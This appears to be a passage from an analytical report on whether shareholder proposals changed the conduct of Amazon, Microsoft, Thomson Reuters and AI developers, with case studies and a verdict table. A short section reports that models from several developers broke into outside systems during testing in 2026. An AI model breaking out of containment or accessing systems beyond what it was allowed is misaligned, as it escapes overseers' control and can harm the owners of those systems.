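A company's stated reasons for a change are weak evidence of whether shareholder pressure caused it. Crediting shareholders is easy and may please them, but it also encourages them to file more proposals, so a company may not mention a request that worked.

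A company can respond to shareholder pressure by publishing information, adopting a policy, or changing what it builds and sells. Shareholders mostly ask for information, which is the easiest of these to grant. A published policy can still matter later if someone shows that the company broke it, as a newspaper did at Microsoft.

### Amazon and facial recognition

Amazon sells Rekognition, image-analysis software that can match faces. In 2019 its shareholders voted on two proposals about selling the software to governments. Amazon had tried to keep both off the ballot, but the SEC said in April that the company had to allow a vote, according to CNN (2019).

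A proposal that Amazon stop selling the software to government agencies won about 2% of the vote, Reuters reported. The other proposal, which asked for a study of the risks to civil and human rights, won 28% of all votes and 37% of the votes not controlled by Jeff Bezos, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. Evidently, far more shareholders wanted to know about the risks than wanted Amazon to give up the business.

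Shareholders voted again on the request for a study at Amazon's meeting on 27 May 2020, and it received 31.9% of the vote. Two days earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd. On 10 June, during protests across the country, Amazon announced that it would not let police use its facial recognition for a year.

The filers had raised the problem more than a year before Amazon's pause, so they pass the easiest part of the test. But according to PRI, Amazon said it was pausing to give Congress time to write rules. IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the facial recognition business, and the day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Three companies with different shareholders acted within four days, which suggests a common cause, and the protests are the obvious one. In a later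 proposal at Amazon, which PRI published, even the filers linked the pause to the movement against police brutality. Candriam, an asset manager that supported the filers, said in a voting rationale also published by PRI that Amazon had followed other large technology companies.

The details of the decision also suggest that shareholders had little influence. Amazon partly adopted a measure that about 98% of votes had opposed a year earlier, and did not produce the study that nearly a third had just supported. The votes may have helped slightly, since Amazon's managers had already spent two years answering questions about police use and knew that the subject worried big investors. But Amazon seems very unlikely to have acted that June without the protests.

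Amazon later extended the pause indefinitely. The pause applies to the police but not to all government agencies, so shareholders kept filing proposals. ICCR (2023), a coalition of mostly religious investors, reports that support reached 37.5% in 2023, three years after the pause began.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that had stored surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. Shareholders had filed a proposal about customers' misuse of Microsoft's technology nearly three months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the proposal led to the decision.

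Press coverage had begun even earlier. According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Microsoft worked closely with the Israeli military, and that the military's use of commercial AI had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In a May statement that did not mention shareholders, Microsoft (2025) responded to "concerns from our employees and the public". It said it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

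On 1 July, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million of stock filed their proposal, according to *Risky Business* (2025), a briefing supporting it. They asked for a report on how well Microsoft's checks worked, but did not ask Microsoft to stop serving any customer. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened a new review nine days later and disabled the services on 25 September.

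Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees that day in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get itself, because it does not look at what customers store. He added that he knew many employees cared about the subject, but he did not mention shareholders. His account is unusually good evidence that the newspaper made the difference, since Microsoft's earlier review of the same customer had found nothing. Microsoft's existing ban on using its services for mass surveillance also mattered, because it left the company little excuse for not acting once The Guardian had published.

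Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the shareholders' proposal, says employees had been warning about these risks since 2024. The group also says Microsoft fired four workers who had joined protests, and it cites a Bloomberg report that the company asked the FBI for help tracking the protesters.

Shareholders have a better claim to have influenced Microsoft's procedures. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* listed shareholders, along with employees and the public, among those who had raised concerns. The company said it would

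- strengthen its human rights review before it signs contracts related to national security
- look again at how employees abroad hold security clearances from foreign governments
- review its rules on acceptable use periodically, as circumstances change
- give employees more guidance on those rules
- let employees report worries through the new Trusted Technology Review portal.

Microsoft credited many of these ideas to its outside law firm, Covington & Burling. The press treated the changes as a consequence of the inquiry, according to BHRRC's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). But they also relate closely to the proposal, which had won 26.3% of the vote six months earlier. The stricter review of new contracts is the change most likely to have resulted from that vote. Publishing the summary is a less likely result, because Microsoft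 had promised in August 2025 to make the review's findings public.

Some investors opposed the proposal. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), campaigned against it, and the ADL welcomed its defeat as a setback for the movement to boycott Israel (ADL, 2025). According to GeekWire, the proxy adviser ISS supported the proposal and its rival Glass Lewis opposed it. Microsoft could therefore cite support from some shareholders whatever it decided.

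The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft still sells the Israeli defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation, and the proposal's supporters count at least 635 active subscriptions. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud company. If the ministry did so, Microsoft changed its own conduct but did little to reduce the surveillance.

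### Thomson Reuters and the Canadian union

The best evidence of shareholders changing a company's policy comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers but does not build the most advanced AI models. It also sells CLEAR, a database that combines public and private records about people. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses CLEAR in its investigations. The Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, owns about 70% of the shares, so other shareholders can't pass a proposal without the family's support.

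The B.C. General Employees' Union (BCGEU), a Canadian union and shareholder, has pressed Thomson Reuters about ICE since 2019, according to LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 2* (2026). Its first proposal won 30% of the independent vote, according to BCGEU's *30% of Independent Shareholders call on Thomson Reuters to Examine Risks* (2020). In 2021 ISS recommended voting for a similar proposal, and the votes in favour rose from 33 million to at least 84 million, which BCGEU calculated was at least 70% of the independent vote.

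In 2022 the union filed another proposal. Thomson Reuters had been relying on its Trust Principles, which date from 1941 and exist to protect the independence of Reuters' journalists. The union asked the board to review whether these principles were useful for managing human rights risks, and whether the United Nations' guiding principles for business would be better. It withdrew the proposal in return for commitments that the company published in its *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders*.

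| What the union asked for | What Thomson Reuters agreed |
|---|---|
| A review of whether the Trust Principles suit human rights risks | No review, but the UN principles would apply alongside them |
| A review of whether the UN principles would be better | Adoption of the UN principles across the whole company |
| Publication of the results in the 2022 annual report | Publication of "key findings" from a human rights assessment, starting in the second half of 2022 |
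| | An assessment that included products sold to the police, and more talks with the union |

The company gave the union little credit. It said the work had begun several months before the 2022 proposal arrived, and a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the assessment was separate from the union's campaign, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters to review contracts, including data used to track immigrants* (2022). But the assessment began in 2021, after the union's first proposal and in the same year as the 70% vote. The company also faced pressure from campaigners for immigrants, who had criticised it since 2018, and from Californians who had sued it over privacy. It adopted the same UN framework that the union had been recommending to shareholders, which suggests that the union had some influence. The union's president also credited the campaign for immigrants, which seems fair.

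The policy is still in place, but its loose wording, "key findings", has allowed the company to tell investors very little. BCGEU's *The Risk Multiplier* (2026) complains that the 2022 assessment produced only a handful of general bullet points and did not discuss how police use the products. Only one of the five risks it listed touched on harm to the people in the database. The company finished a second assessment in 2025 but had not published the findings by May 2026.

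Thomson Reuters kept selling to ICE. When it accepted the UN principles, it said it had no intention of cutting ties with the agencies that paid to search its database. Two contracts later lapsed, one with the border agency and one for alerts about people entering jail, and a competitor, LexisNexis, effectively took over the jail alerts. In 2026, according to the union, Thomson Reuters renewed and expanded its work for ICE. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) reported a new $125 million award that September. The company never broke its word, since the union had formally asked only for assessments and better principles, but concern about ICE was the reason for the campaign.

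The agreement may also have made later campaigns harder. In 2025 the union asked the company to apply the UN principles to its AI, and the proposal got 4.87% of the vote, according to PRI's *Amend AI governance framework to align with UNGPs at Thomson Reuters corp*. LawNext estimates that this was about 20% of the independent vote, and attributes the fall in support to the company having already adopted the principles. In June 2026 the union asked for an independent assessment of how police and immigration agencies use the products, and got about 3%. If Woodbridge cast the same share of votes in both years, the 2026 proposal won roughly 13% of the independent vote, down from 70% five years earlier.

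PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Thomson Reuters corp* gives the text of the 2026 proposal, which quoted the Norwegian wealth fund's own view that high-risk AI needs independent checks and regular audits. The fund still voted against the proposal. It said Thomson Reuters did not seem to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk, according to CP24's *Shareholder challenge to Thomson Reuters over ICE contracts wins only slim support* (2026). A governance expert suggested to Reuters that big investors either thought the request unnecessary or did not want a confrontation with the Trump administration. Fear of the administration is probably not the whole explanation, because 56% of non-insider votes at Palantir, which also supplies ICE, supported a similar assessment, according to one of the Catholic sisters who filed that proposal.

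### Agreements to withdraw AI proposals

Companies rarely publish their agreements with filers in as much detail as Thomson Reuters did. No agreement to withdraw an AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft seems to be public, though some may exist. Gibson Dunn's count for 2026 leaves four AI proposals that neither reached a vote nor received a no-objection letter, and filers may have withdrawn some of them in return for a promise.

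Microsoft did settle with the National Legal and Policy Center in 2026, though not about AI. The center made a specific request, and Microsoft promised to keep accepting shareholder proposals, which Mr. CorpGov describes as a settlement. Nobody else is known to have pressed the company as directly. The promise required little change from Microsoft, which had been accepting proposals for decades.

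An AI agreement could be just as specific. For example, a filer might withdraw a proposal in return for a promise to publish outside testers' results within 30 days of each major release. A promise to "strengthen oversight of AI" would be easier to get but nearly impossible to check.

### Microsoft's yearly report on responsible AI

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after about 21% of votes supported Arjuna Capital's request for a report on AI-generated misinformation. It has published further editions since. An investor could easily present this as a success for shareholder pressure.

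But Microsoft had already promised a yearly report in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, according to press reports at the time. The vote came later, so it cannot have caused the promise. Microsoft had probably received Arjuna's proposal by then, since its filing deadline falls around the start of July, so the proposal might have played a part. However, three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) were private and faced no such proposals, yet made the same core commitments, which suggests that the government mattered much more.

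Arjuna had also asked for something narrower than the yearly report, which covers Microsoft's whole approach to responsible AI. It wanted Microsoft to assess the danger from misinformation and say whether its remedies worked. The vote may have influenced how much the report said about misinformation, but that would be a small effect.

### Frameworks for severe risks

The leading developers have published frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are the company policies most relevant to catastrophe, but no investor is publicly known to have shaped one.

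Anthropic published the first AI safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and thanked a nonprofit that tests models, now called METR, for its help with the idea. OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs as the deadline arrived. None of the main shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta had asked for such a framework.

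Anthropic's early investors are the most likely exception. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz shared the founders' worries and could talk to them at any time, so they may have discussed the framework before Anthropic published it. But the founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they had little need for an investor to suggest the subject.

### The 2026 break-ins

It is too early to judge how shareholders will respond to the incidents of 2026, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems. The 2026 annual meetings at Alphabet and Meta came too soon for shareholders to file proposals about the incidents. Proposals for the spring 2027 meetings are mostly due around the end of 2026, and investors who raised the incidents privately may not disclose this until their next stewardship reports. Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot file proposals yet.

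The break-ins did not put investors off buying. They were public knowledge by November, when Anthropic held its record share offering.

If the companies now improve how they contain their models during tests, shareholders will find it hard to claim credit, because governments and the companies' engineers and customers want the same improvements. A shareholder could make a stronger claim by soon requesting a specific change, such as an outside audit of test environments before each round of security testing, and keeping a dated copy of the request.

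### How employees, governments, customers and the press compare

Employees have won the biggest changes, but only where the company could not easily replace them. OpenAI's staff reversed the firing of Sam Altman in five days. If they had left, the company would have had almost nobody to build its models. At Thomson Reuters, about 200 employees asked managers in March 2026 not to renew a $22.8 million contract with ICE, but the company could carry on selling a database without them. Managers held listening sessions and a company-wide meeting, then reportedly shut down discussion of the subject on the internal messaging system. One organiser says in a lawsuit that the company fired her for her part in the protest.

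Governments and courts can make promises enforceable. Californians who sued Thomson Reuters over privacy won a $27.5 million settlement in 2024 that required the company to improve its safeguards and carry out more audits. The union had no comparable way to enforce the UN principles.

Governments also buy AI, and their contract terms can undo what shareholders have won. BCGEU points to draft terms for American government contracts under which AI systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a supplier's own policies. If the government adopts those terms, a company that has promised shareholders it will restrict how agencies use its AI might have to choose between the promise and the contract.

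Other businesses can sometimes act faster than shareholders. An American clearing house for utility records stopped selling people's data to brokers in 2021, which cut off one of CLEAR's sources. Two contractors, Capgemini and Stantec, sold or ended their immigration work in 2026. Some legal scholars have urged lawyers to stop paying for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, but there is no sign that enough have done so to matter.

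Journalists found the facts in the Microsoft case. Publicity also influenced ICE, a Thomson Reuters customer. After a public outcry and another letter from employees, ICE, rather than Thomson Reuters, backed off their exclusive contract for work on voter fraud, according to Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters*. That contract may have been part of the $125 million award.

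Shareholders are more persistent than most of these groups. Press coverage and protests fade, but Amazon still had to answer shareholders' questions about facial recognition in 2023, and the Canadian union is in its eighth year of pressing Thomson Reuters. A proposal also forces the board to reply in writing, and employees and journalists can check the company's conduct against that reply. Shareholders may therefore do more good by sustaining other people's pressure than by applying their own.

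### Could investors have more influence in private?

Investors who negotiate privately often agree to keep quiet afterwards, so the public record probably understates what they achieve. Some companies privately told the coalition on ethical AI that it had prompted or hastened their AI principles. Tallinn may have encouraged the safety conditions in DeepMind's sale to Google, though nobody involved has said so. The public learned how closely Microsoft had discussed OpenAI's new directors with Altman only because Elon Musk's lawsuit forced the release of the messages. Microsoft was a far more important investor than any pension fund and was not asking for more safety, but it had influence that almost nobody outside could see.

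Studies of other issues also suggest that there should be some hidden successes. The investor in Dimson, Karakaş and Li's first study succeeded 13% of the time on environmental and social matters. If large investors made 50 serious requests about AI and succeeded at the same rate, six or seven would have worked. Most of those successes would be new disclosures or policies, and some would have happened without the requests.

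There is good reason to doubt that the hidden successes include anything dramatic, because fund managers fill their yearly reports with much smaller ones. A manager that had persuaded Alphabet to delay a dangerous model would badly want to say so, if not at once then within a few years. The longer nobody makes such a claim, the less likely it is that this happened.

The usual statistical methods can't settle whether shareholder pressure has changed what AI companies do, because there are only about seven leading developers. Even if an investor chose at random which of them to approach, the results would mean little. The most convincing evidence would be a company's own documents, such as minutes in which directors discuss an investor's letter and then approve what the investor requested. Lawsuits occasionally make such documents public. Former executives could also say what changed their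 minds, once they no longer have to defend the company.

Investors could produce some of the evidence themselves. Before meeting a developer, they could deposit a sealed, dated list of requests with a body such as PRI, which would publish it two years later whatever the outcome. Readers could then see which requests failed as well as which succeeded, and check whether the investor had asked before the company acted. This would take little effort, and investors confident of their influence would have good reason to do it.

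### Cases and verdicts

| Case | What changed | Did investors ask first? | Other pressures | Has it lasted? | Investors' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's pause on police use of facial recognition, 2020 | Sales | Yes, but most supported only a study | Mass protests; IBM's exit | Yes, indefinitely | Minor at most |
| Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200, 2025 | Sales | Yes, but for a report | The Guardian; employees | No sign of reversal | Minor at most |
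| Microsoft's new human rights checks, 2025–26 | Policy | Yes | Employees; press; outside lawyers | Too early to tell | Probably some |
| Thomson Reuters' adoption of UN principles, 2022 | Policy, with little disclosure | Yes, from 2020 | Immigrants' campaigners; a privacy lawsuit | Yes | Substantial |
| Thomson Reuters' sales to ICE | Little; the company expanded its work in 2026 | For assessments, not an end to sales | Employees; campaigners | Not applicable | No visible effect |
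| Microsoft's yearly report on responsible AI, from 2024 | Disclosure | Probably, for a narrower report | The White House | Yes | Minor |
| Microsoft's promise to keep accepting proposals, 2026 | Policy, not about AI | Yes | Little | Runs through 2027 | Probably decisive |
| AI principles at companies the ethical AI coalition approached | Disclosure | Yes | ChatGPT's release; European law | Mostly unknown | Some |
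| Developers' frameworks for severe risks, from 2023 | Policy | No public sign | Governments; nonprofits; developers' own staff | Yes | None known |
| Containment of models after the 2026 break-ins | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Governments; customers; developers' own staff | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
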